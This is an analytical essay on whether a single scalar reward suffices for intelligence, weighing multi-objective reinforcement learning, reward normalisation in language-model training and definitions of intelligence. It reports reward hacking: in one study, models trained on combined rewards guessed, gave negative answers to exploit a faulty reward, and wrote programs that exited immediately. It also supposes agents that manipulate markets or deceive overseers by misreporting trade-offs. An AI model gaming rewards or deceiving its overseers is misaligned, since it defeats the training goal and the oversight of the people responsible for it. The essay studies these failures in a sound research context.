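The fast style is cheapest at a fuel price of 1, the moderate style at 2 and the slow style at 5. A car that stores the minutes and litres for all three can recalculate the totals when the price changes and switch styles at once. If it stores only the total cost of 21 for fast driving, it can't work out the new total, because it has no record of how much of the 21 was for fuel.

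The car doesn't have to drive every style equally often to learn about it. Let Q_w(s, a) be the vector of returns it predicts if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy suited to weights w. After a step that brings the reward vector r and leads to state s′, it updates this prediction:

Q_w(s, a) ← Q_w(s, a) + α[r + γQ_w(s′, a*) − Q_w(s, a)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, and a* is the action in s′ with the highest weighted sum under w. Suppose the car predicts a return of (−36, −4) in minutes and litres for the moderate style. It then spends one minute and 0.3 litres, and predicts (−36, −3.9) from its new position. Without discounting, these add up to a return of (−37, −4.2), so with α = 0.5 the new prediction is (−36.5, −4.1). The car can use the same step to update its predictions for every other set of weights.

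A defender of scalar reward can again reply with state augmentation, adding the fuel price to the state as hunger was added before. A car trained with a single reward at many fuel prices would learn to drive fast when fuel is cheap and slowly when it is expensive, so it too would change its driving as soon as the price changed.

The remaining difference is mainly in how much each car learns from one trip. The scalar car learns what the trip cost at the price it was charged, while the vector car can work out what the same trip would have cost at any price. The scalar car could do this too if it read its clock and fuel gauge and knew the formula for its reward, but it would then effectively have the vector. Neither car is ready for an objective that nobody recorded. If residents complain about noise, a car that never measured noise has to start learning about it. The critics suggest that an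 agent could also learn about factors that currently carry no weight, in case they matter later.

An agent with a scalar reward can also set itself subgoals. The critics describe a team of rovers searching another planet for signs of life. The rovers would learn very slowly from one reward at the end of the search, and short-term rewards for useful steps would help. The critics also cite experiments in which splitting one rare reward into several sped up learning. In these cases the extra rewards serve a single goal, so they support separate signals as a method of learning, not as a description of the agent's purpose.

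### One learner for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests separate rewards on a task much like the squirrel's. An agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It has four internal levels, one for each resource, which fall slightly at every step and rise where the matching resource is plentiful. It can see its levels and the resources in the nine squares around it. The levels start at 0.5, and the agent has a single life of 30,000 steps to learn to keep them at 5.

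In one design, a single neural network learned from Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the fall in total drive. In the other, four smaller networks each learned from a reward for one need and estimated the value of every possible move. The agent combined these estimates only when choosing a move, by adding them and usually picking the move with the highest sum. Both designs had the same inputs and about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and both used the discount factor that suited the single network best.

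Both agents explored at first by making some random moves. The researchers cut the share of random moves to 1% over a period that ranged from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better when this period was longer, while the agent with four learners needed almost no random exploration to match or beat the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. When the agent heads for food because it is hungry, the network for water gets data from places the agent would not have visited in search of water.

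Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far outside the range that either agent had experienced. The agent with four learners kept the other three levels steady, but the agent with one learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The two designs' different reward formulas could also explain this second result. The single learner's total drive was the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers, while each separate learner's drive was the square of its own deviation. Suppose all four levels are 1 unit from their set points. Correcting one of them earns the single learner 2 − √3, or about 0.27. If another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 units from its set point, the same correction earns only about 0.002. A separate learner earns 1 in both cases. The single learner may have neglected the other needs because its formula gave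 it almost no reward for meeting them. A fairer test would reward the single learner with the sum of the four separate rewards.

The experiment changed the networks as well as the rewards, and dividing a network can help by itself. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents made of specialised modules handled unfamiliar versions of a navigation task better than agents with one undivided network, even when the undivided agents had ten times the usual training. The modules split the computation but not the reward. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes a method that trains several value estimates on different samples of experience, which also helps an agent adapt without forgetting. A comparison with four learners that all received the same scalar reward would show how much of the benefit comes from having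 four learners.

The researchers followed this work with *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), which tested the design in a wider variety of environments. It reports the same advantages in exploration and adaptation, and that agents with separate learners coped better as the number of needs grew. It attributes these results partly to more efficient internal representations. Later work treats the design as an extension of Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Yoshida and colleagues describe it as a set of sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action, and *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) discusses sub-networks that learn different policies from separate reward components.

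An agent with separate learners has to change how much each one counts as the agent's needs change. Dulberg and colleagues' design does this without anyone setting weights, because each drive is a squared deviation, so the most pressing need has the most influence on the sum. The drawback of simple addition is that, with the standard learning rule, each learner predicts what would happen if it chose all the later moves, although the other learners will influence them too. Dulberg and colleagues suggest adding another learner to adjust the weights of the drives, but they had not yet tried this.

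### Several rewards for one language model

Developers of language models routinely merge objectives. After training a model on a large body of text, they often improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a program or another model scores them. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the policy-gradient methods developers use for this all maximise the expected value of one reward. A developer who cares about correctness, format and length usually scores each one and adds the scores together.

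A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely, and how strongly.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that adding rewards together before normalising them can erase differences between them. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one answer earns nothing, the other gets the same normalised score whether it earns one point or two. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately, by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, and then adds the results.

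| Points earned by the two answers | Advantages if the rewards are added first | Advantages if each is normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

If the rewards are added before they are normalised, an answer that succeeds on both counts gets no more encouragement than one that succeeds on only one. Normalising each reward separately restores the difference. It doesn't help when one answer is correct but badly formatted and the other is well formatted but wrong, because the two normalised rewards cancel out. Liu and colleagues state that their method would distinguish between three answers that each earn one of the two points, but with equal weights the rewards cancel out there too.

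In experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, normalising each reward separately gave better results than adding the rewards together first. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one small model and up to 2.3% for another, and more answers stayed within the length limit. When the rewards were added first, the mathematics model's correctness score began to fall after about 400 training steps.

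*Decomposer* (2026), a project that turns written music into computer programs, points out that merging also favours whichever reward varies most. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use task, the correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily outweigh format in a plain sum. Other researchers have adopted the new method, for instance to train the search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

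This is good evidence that the order of merging and normalising matters. It is weaker evidence against scalar reward itself, since totals of 1 and 2 are different numbers until the algorithm divides by their spread. Leaving out that division was not enough, though, because in the tool-use task the model then learned to call tools correctly but failed to learn the format. Even the new method ends with a single number for each answer, so it only postpones the merger.

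### When the easier reward takes over

Normalising each reward separately doesn't prevent a model from pursuing an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

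| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Under the three rules in the middle of the table, the model stopped working through problems and guessed, because a short guess always earns the brevity reward, while careful work earns the correctness reward only some of the time. If a long, careful answer is right 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 on average under equal weights, and a short guess earns at least 1. Neither reward was faulty in itself, since brevity is a reasonable goal and short correct solutions existed.

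Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 does not always remove the incentive to guess, even though careful work then earns 0.54 on average and a wrong guess only 0.1. On a hard question, the answers in a group can all be wrong. Their rewards are then 0 or 0.1, and dividing by the spread gives the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Training therefore encourages guessing just as strongly, however small the weight on brevity.

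The solution that worked gives no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. In its simplest form, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. Compared with training on correctness alone, this made answers 44% shorter but lowered the share of problems solved by about 5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had also found that a model may pursue an easy reward regardless of its weight, and they recommended the same kind of condition.

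The experiment shows that a plain sum was the wrong scalar, not that the model needed a vector, because the successful reward is also a scalar. Some nonlinear rules fail too. When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both short and correct, the model again collapsed into guessing and solved 21.9% of the problems, because a long correct answer received no reward.

Keeping the rewards apart did help the researchers decide which one to put first. They trained the model briefly on each reward alone and measured how far its behaviour moved from its starting point. In their mathematics and programming tests, the secondary reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness reward did, so they prioritised correctness. They acknowledge that this procedure assumes one objective deserves priority, and that a reward that changes the model little may still be the wrong one to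 prioritise.

Adding objectives can also give models new ways to earn reward without solving the problem. In another test, Li and colleagues deliberately included a faulty reward for negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers almost every time and solved 4.1% of the problems. In a programming test, a reward for very short running times taught models to write programs that exited immediately. The smaller model then solved none of the problems, compared with 32.5% when it trained on correctness alone.

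People can also make mistakes when they combine good objectives. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific research, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary criteria. The reward is meant to put the primary criteria first. But under the published formula, a proposal that meets at least four primary criteria gets one point for each of those and none for the secondary criteria, while any other proposal gets a point for every criterion it meets. A perfect proposal therefore scores 5, and one that fails two primary criteria but meets all the others scores 7. The trained model still improved on most criteria, so it doesn't seem to have exploited this flaw much, but a stronger learner might.

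### Learning separate rewards from people

Designers often can't write down a reward for each objective, but people can say which of two examples they prefer. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to learn a vector reward. In one simulation, a running robot has one teacher who prefers speed and another who prefers slow, economical movement. The system learns a separate reward model from each teacher and trains six policies, each with different weights on the two rewards. All six learn from a shared store of experience, and performance fell sharply when the researchers removed it.

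They compared this with two agents that merged the teachers' preferences. One learned a single reward model from all the comparisons, and the other averaged two separate reward models. Neither agent made progress in any of the four simulated tasks. This is understandable when teachers want opposite things. If one prefers the faster of two runs and the other prefers the slower, a single model learns that neither run is better.

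The comparison favours the vector method, however, because the researchers judged each system by the best result it could offer each teacher. When a system has six policies, a fast one can satisfy the first teacher and a slow one the second. An agent with only one policy has no such choice, and neither does an animal with one body. The test therefore shows the value of offering several policies when users can each pick their own, but it is weaker evidence of how well a single agent can balance conflicting drives.

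A fairer test is against a rival method that also learned a vector reward and kept six policies. *LEMUR* covered a clearly better range of trade-offs in one of the four tasks, and in the other three the difference was within one standard deviation. Most tests used simulated teachers, but in a small trial two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour, and the system learned policies that balanced their preferences.

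Each of the six policies still maximised a single weighted sum of the learned rewards. Keeping the rewards in a vector let the system produce many such policies and leave the choice among them until later.

### Are single-objective agents more dangerous?

On safety, the critics first compare Silver and colleagues' pebble collector to Bostrom's paper clip maximiser. They consider the unrestricted maximisation of a single reward "inherently dangerous", even if it produces intelligence. In their less extreme example, a program that trades a household's solar power may learn to bluff or manipulate the market if its only reward is the household's comfort and savings.

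But the danger in these examples comes from what the reward leaves out. An agent that collected pebbles and shells under two separate rewards would be no safer than one that collected only pebbles. A separate reward for honest trading might stop the energy program from bluffing, but so might a large enough penalty for bluffing in its single reward. If both versions of the program weighed honesty and savings the same way, they would have the same best policies.

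The critics also mention agents that aim for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. A scalar reward can express this too. Under Keramati and Gutkin's reward, for example, an agent has no reason to gather food without limit, because eating past the set point lowers its reward.

The critics' claim is easier to defend as one about human error. They argue that designers will usually find it easier to specify several objectives than to find one number that captures them all. A missing objective, such as honesty, is probably easier to notice in a list than in a complicated formula. However, someone still has to decide how to combine the objectives, which is where Li and colleagues' models failed. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, support the critics on the whole, arguing that a single moral reward hides trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit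 it. They also acknowledge that moral objectives usually lack a common scale, and that a set of the best trade-offs doesn't determine which one to use. They leave open whether an agent can ultimately avoid reducing all its ethical guidance to one scalar.

### Reviewing and adjusting the trade-offs

The critics propose that people oversee agents through a cycle they call review-and-adjust. The agent first learns a set of policies that covers every plausible way of weighing its objectives. An overseer selects one policy, and the agent carries it out. The overseer then reviews the results and the agent's explanation of its choice, and can change the weights, pick another policy or add a missing objective. Reviews can follow an incident or happen regularly.

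In the car example, an overseer could see that the car had saved 6 minutes by burning 2 extra litres, and could change the weights if that seemed wasteful. The overseer could not see this trade-off from a total cost of 21 alone. The critics add that an agent could recognise a trade-off it had never faced and ask for help. They imagine a parrot flying into an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should consult a person or shut down safely if there is time, and otherwise act and report what it did for later review.

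Li and colleagues' results support part of this proposal. During training, the combined reward rose while correctness collapsed, so anyone who watched only the total would have thought the model was improving. Separate records revealed the problem, but developers can keep such records while training on a scalar reward, as these researchers did. So oversight requires separate measurements but doesn't require a vector reward. The measurements must also be sound, since a record of negative answers would have shown steady progress in the model that had learned to cheat.

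Choosing among trade-offs also gets harder as the number of objectives grows. If an overseer sets each weight in steps of 0.1, and the weights add up to 1, there are 11 possible settings for two objectives, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Many settings would lead to the same behaviour, and an agent that takes the weights as an input doesn't need a separate policy for each setting, but the overseer would still need some way to find the right setting. Schwartz's list alone has ten values, and people disagree about how to rank them.

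The critics propose the cycle but report no experiment in which overseers caught more mistakes with it. They accept that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, but they still think explicit objectives would make it more transparent than a single reward would. That is plausible if the agent reports its trade-offs honestly, but an agent that can deceive its overseers could misreport the five numbers as easily as a single reward.

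## What does a plurality of drives mean for defining intelligence by reward?

McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and Sutton's reward hypothesis treats every goal as the maximisation of a reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that if both are right, an agent that could maximise any reward could achieve any goal, so solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

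Plural drives cast doubt on only the second premise, and only if together they form a goal that no reward can express. The squirrel that must not lose water on average has such a goal. A solution to reinforcement learning would then not cover every goal. This limitation may matter little in practice, because an agent can still pursue the squirrel's goal if a second process keeps adjusting its reward.

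Bowling and colleagues add that solving reinforcement learning may also be necessary, since a system that could achieve all goals would at least implicitly maximise expected reward. Plural drives weaken this claim less, because maximising a given reward is itself a goal. A system that could achieve every goal could therefore maximise that reward, even if some of its other goals had no matching reward.

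### Does the critics' case reach the reward-is-enough hypothesis?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only that pursuing some reward produces the abilities associated with intelligence, so it could be true even if some goals cannot be expressed as a reward. To refute it, critics would have to find an ability that an agent with one reward would never acquire, however demanding its world.

The strongest objection in *Scalar reward is not enough* concerns generalisation to new tasks. The paper argues that an agent that has seen only its current reward can't adapt when that reward changes. But Silver and colleagues use generalisation to mean adapting to new circumstances while the reward stays the same. Their example is a fruit-eating animal that comes across new trees, gets injured or lives through a drought.

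One unchanging reward can also require an agent to take on new tasks. Suppose an agent earns +1 for every satisfied customer. On Monday the customers want bread, and on Tuesday one of them wants a chair mended. To do well, the agent would have to learn to take up unfamiliar work on request, even though its reward stayed the same. It would struggle only if somebody replaced customer satisfaction with a different reward. That matters to a designer, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks an ability.

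The critics have a stronger case against the claim that animal intelligence is in fact reward maximisation. Silver and colleagues write that all of an animal's abilities "subserve a singular goal of maximising that animal or agent's reward". One animal whose drives didn't combine into a single reward would be a counterexample, regardless of what artificial agents can do. The experiments on jays and on dopamine neurons haven't yet produced a clear counterexample.

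Most of the explanation would still hold even with a clear counterexample. A squirrel with separate rewards for food and safety would still have to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and tell hawks from pigeons, and it would have these abilities because they served its drives. Silver and colleagues would only have to give up the word "singular". The critics could accept the rest, since they argue for "explicitly multi-objective models of reward maximisation". The McGill lecture slides on the 2021 paper suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title, which does not specify the number of rewards.

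Some critics object to defining intelligence by reward at all, so replacing one reward with several would not answer them. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation can't explain knowledge, perception, language or the other abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. It traces the idea to radical behaviourism and to the self-interested "economic man" of political economy. Silver and colleagues respond to the comparison with behaviourism that a reinforcement learning agent may build up and use an internal state.

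### A reward for whatever the agent does

For any behaviour, it is easy to find a reward that the behaviour maximises. The agent gets 1 whenever it follows the rule that describes the behaviour, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always follows the rule has a return of 10, the highest possible. By this method, a stone lying still and a moth circling a lamp both maximise a reward. If an agent acts at random, a reward that is the same for every action makes its behaviour optimal, but it makes all other behaviour optimal too.

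Such a reward can also fit any evidence of plural drives. One example is the squirrel whose hunger beats its thirst, whose thirst beats its fear, and whose fear beats its hunger. A reward of +1 for eating when hungry and thirsty, drinking when thirsty and frightened, and hiding when frightened and hungry makes all its choices optimal. This reward is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. If defenders of scalar reward may use rewards like this, no observation of animals could count against their view, and we learn nothing about animals from the claim that they maximise a reward.

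Bowling and colleagues see a related problem in defining a goal as a way of behaving. An agent could then achieve its goal just by carrying out the behaviour, which would require almost none of McCarthy's "computational part". If goals are preferences between histories, the agent still has to work out how to bring about the histories it prefers.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat argues that Silver and colleagues' reasoning is circular because they define intelligence as the ability to maximise reward and then use reward maximisation to explain how intelligence arises. He compares this to the would-be doctor in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to make people sleep.

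The charge would be fair if "intelligence" meant only success at gaining reward. But Silver and colleagues also make claims about particular abilities, and researchers can test whether an agent recognises faces or follows a conversation without counting the pebbles it has collected. If an agent became very good at collecting pebbles in a rich world but never learned to recognise anything, that would be evidence against Silver and colleagues' hypothesis.

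Silver and colleagues limit their claim to rewards that correspond to "pragmatic goals". They do this to try to exclude rewards chosen to produce a particular behaviour, such as a reward for grammatical sentences. But they don't define a pragmatic goal, so it is less clear that this limit excludes a reward for circling lamps.

Sutton put the view more broadly in an online debate reported by TechTalks, saying that in reinforcement learning "the goal is to maximize an arbitrary reward signal." If an observer may pick the signal after seeing the behaviour, this is the trivial claim again. It has content if somebody else picks the signal and the agent has to learn to maximise it. The stone fails this test because it stays still even when the reward is for moving.

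### Restrictions that give the claim content

Three restrictions on the reward would make the claim about animals testable.

- **It should be simple.** If a squirrel meets 1,000 different situations, a reward that merely copies its behaviour needs an entry for each one. Keramati and Gutkin's formula for energy and water needs two set points and two exponents. A formula with ten drives would still be short, but one that needed a new correction after every experiment would not.
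- **It should be fixed in advance.** Researchers can estimate a reward from some of an animal's choices and use it to predict others. For the gray jays, a reward with one fixed value for each option, estimated from two of the tests, made a definite prediction about the third, and the prediction failed.
- **The animal should be able to sense it.** Bowling and colleagues distinguish a reward that an agent can compute from its own observations from one that an outside observer supplies. A squirrel has no outside observer, so its reward has to depend on something that its body registers. Researchers can then change that signal and see whether the behaviour changes with it, as they did when they gave starlings extra food.

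The last restriction excludes fitness, and probably "survival" as well. The critics similarly argue that describing a squirrel as maximising a reward called "survival" doesn't help anyone understand how that reward works, or build a signal that would make another agent behave like a squirrel. Sutton seems to accept the restriction, since his lecture slides describe reward as "goals in terms of experience".

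These restrictions also make plural drives relevant again. A short formula over bodily signals, fixed before the experiment, can fail because an animal's drives don't combine as the formula says. But that failure refutes only that formula. A defender can propose another, and this is reasonable if the new formula is also short and predicts something new.

Philosophers still disagree about what a reward would be in a person. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us, and describes opposing demands on the answer. One is that a reward must supply the signals from which a creature learns. This favours something simple, which is hard to reconcile with a reward that covers equality, loyalty and the rest of the critics' list.

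### Scoring an agent across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid the trivial reward by testing the agent on every reward. They condense definitions of intelligence by psychologists into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To define intelligence mathematically, Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell the agent its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words would require more language than even a dog has. They chose a signal that indicates how good the agent's current situation is, much as a trainer uses treats. They use a scalar reward because it is the simplest way to communicate a goal, and they offer no evidence that animals' goals take this form.

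Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight.

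A specialist scores badly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would do extremely well at chess, but chess is a complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue would do poorly in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner, which just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, would score higher. A stone gets full reward in an environment that rewards lying still, but none in the equally simple one that rewards moving. An environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it doesn't affect how they rank.

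Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also depend on the reference machine that runs the programs (roughly, the programming language), as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) stresses. Legg and Hutter argue that changing the machine alters each K by a limited number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial" and defines a wider family of measures that allow any non-negative weights.

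Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this reason for the weights.

### Two agents and two objectives

Legg and Hutter value their measure partly because it compares all agents "on a single scale". Vector rewards don't provide such a scale. Suppose there are only two environments, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and each gives one reward for food and another for safety. The numbers in brackets are expected returns for food and safety.

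| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment with weight 1/2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Environment with weight 1/4 | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Weighted total | (0.55, 0.25) | (0.30, 0.45) |
| Utility if food and safety count equally | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Utility if safety counts twice as much | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Agent A is better at finding food and agent B is better at staying safe, so neither dominates the other. If food and safety count equally, A is more intelligent, but if safety counts twice as much, B is. Without a utility function to weigh food against safety, we can't rank A against B, although both still rank above an agent whose total reward is 0.2 for food and 0.1 for safety.

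Legg and Hutter would probably dislike this result. They rejected a fixed discount factor in their measure because they wanted a single definition of intelligence, not one that varies with a free parameter. A utility function that somebody has to choose is a much larger free parameter. It also makes the score partly a judgement about what the agent ought to want, when the measure is meant to assess how well the agent gets what it wants.

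If the utility function is nonlinear, it matters whether we apply it before or after summing across environments. Suppose an agent has returns of (1, 0) in one environment and (0, 1) in another of equal weight. Its totals are balanced, but a hawk eats it in the first environment and it starves in the second. A measure meant to reward balance would have to apply the utility function within each environment before summing.

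Each environment then gives a single number again, which Legg and Hutter's measure can handle unchanged. They let rewards depend on the whole history, so their sum over environments already includes those that reward an agent for the smaller of its food and safety totals. A vector measure adds something only when nobody has settled how the objectives trade off, or when no scalar reward can express the goal.

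A definition of intelligence may justify only a partial ranking. Silver and colleagues say that different rewards in different environments may lead to forms of intelligence with "incomparable" abilities, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. They also disagree with Legg and Hutter that general intelligence has to be a score across many environments, because they think it can come from maximising one reward in a single environment as rich as the natural world.

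Psychologists have long argued about whether human intelligence is one ability or many, and having many drives doesn't settle the question. Legg and Hutter describe Louis Thurstone's theory of seven primary mental abilities and Charles Spearman's finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A creature could have seven separate abilities but only one drive, or use one general ability to serve seven drives.

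Another option is to define intelligence without reward. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including reward optimisation, and prefers one based on prediction. Silver and colleagues had objected that prediction alone doesn't tell an agent what to do. Chen's definition meets this objection by adding the ability to benefit from predictions. But for an animal with several drives, someone still has to say what counts as a benefit, which again means weighing the drives against each other.

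### Where the authors stand now

Researchers close to the reward hypothesis have become more cautious about it. Abel and colleagues list it as the third dogma of reinforcement learning, but say it doesn't deserve the name because Sutton meant it to organise people's thinking. They want the field to abandon the other two dogmas, the focus on environments instead of agents and the treatment of learning as a search for a final solution. They ask only for "nuance" about the reward hypothesis. They think anyone who writes down a reward should know which goals it excludes, such as those in which a walk on the beach and breakfast can't be measured on the same scale. They suggest that researchers also consider constraints, logical goals and open-ended goals.

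Sutton discussed the hypothesis in 2023 with Julia Haas, a philosopher of mind at DeepMind. According to Taha, they agreed that it has a fundamental role in explaining moral thinking and decisions, but disagreed about how reward relates to pleasure and pain. The discussion separated reward from both. For example, an athlete puts up with painful training for later achievements, and someone may pick up litter partly because other people will approve.

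A scalar reward can account for the athlete, because a return can weigh pain now against success later. It is harder to identify the reward once it is no longer pleasure. If the only evidence that achievement rewards the athlete is that the athlete keeps training, the explanation is trivial in the same way as saying that the moth is rewarded for circling the lamp. Similarly, a person who picks up litter when nobody is watching might do so to avoid guilt, but a defender of the hypothesis would need evidence of the guilt other than the behavior itself.

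Silver and Sutton (2025) give their fullest later account of how to combine many signals in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as costs, exam results, hunger or carbon dioxide levels. They repeat that maximising even one such signal may be enough to produce broad intelligence. But they acknowledge that an agent with one fixed signal doesn't seem to let users steer it towards whatever they want. They also say that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with a single precise reward to open-ended ones with "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards".

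Their proposed solution is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a scalar reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user then reports being unhappy with the results, the network changes the combination.

For example, suppose the reward is one point per hour of sleep plus half a point per 1,000 steps. A day with 7 hours of sleep and 10,000 steps scores 12, and a day with 8 hours and 6,000 steps scores 11, so the agent encourages more walking. If the user then complains of tiredness and the network triples the weight on sleep, the scores become 26 and 27, and the agent encourages more rest.

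This comes close to the critics' proposal that people should review an agent's trade-offs and adjust them. Both start from many signals and expect the weights to change. The main difference is that the critics want explicit trade-offs that an overseer can inspect, whereas a neural network may combine the signals in a way nobody can read. Silver and Sutton's agent also doesn't maximise one fixed combination of sleep and steps. They reply in a footnote that the user's feedback can count as the single overall reward, with the changing combination as a means to it. The user then faces the problem of plural drives, because they may be fitter and more tired at once but have to report one level of satisfaction.

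Silver and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply to Vamplew and colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, and in September described the company as committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. This suggests that Silver's confidence in reward maximisation hasn't weakened, but it doesn't indicate whether the company's agents will learn from one reward or several.
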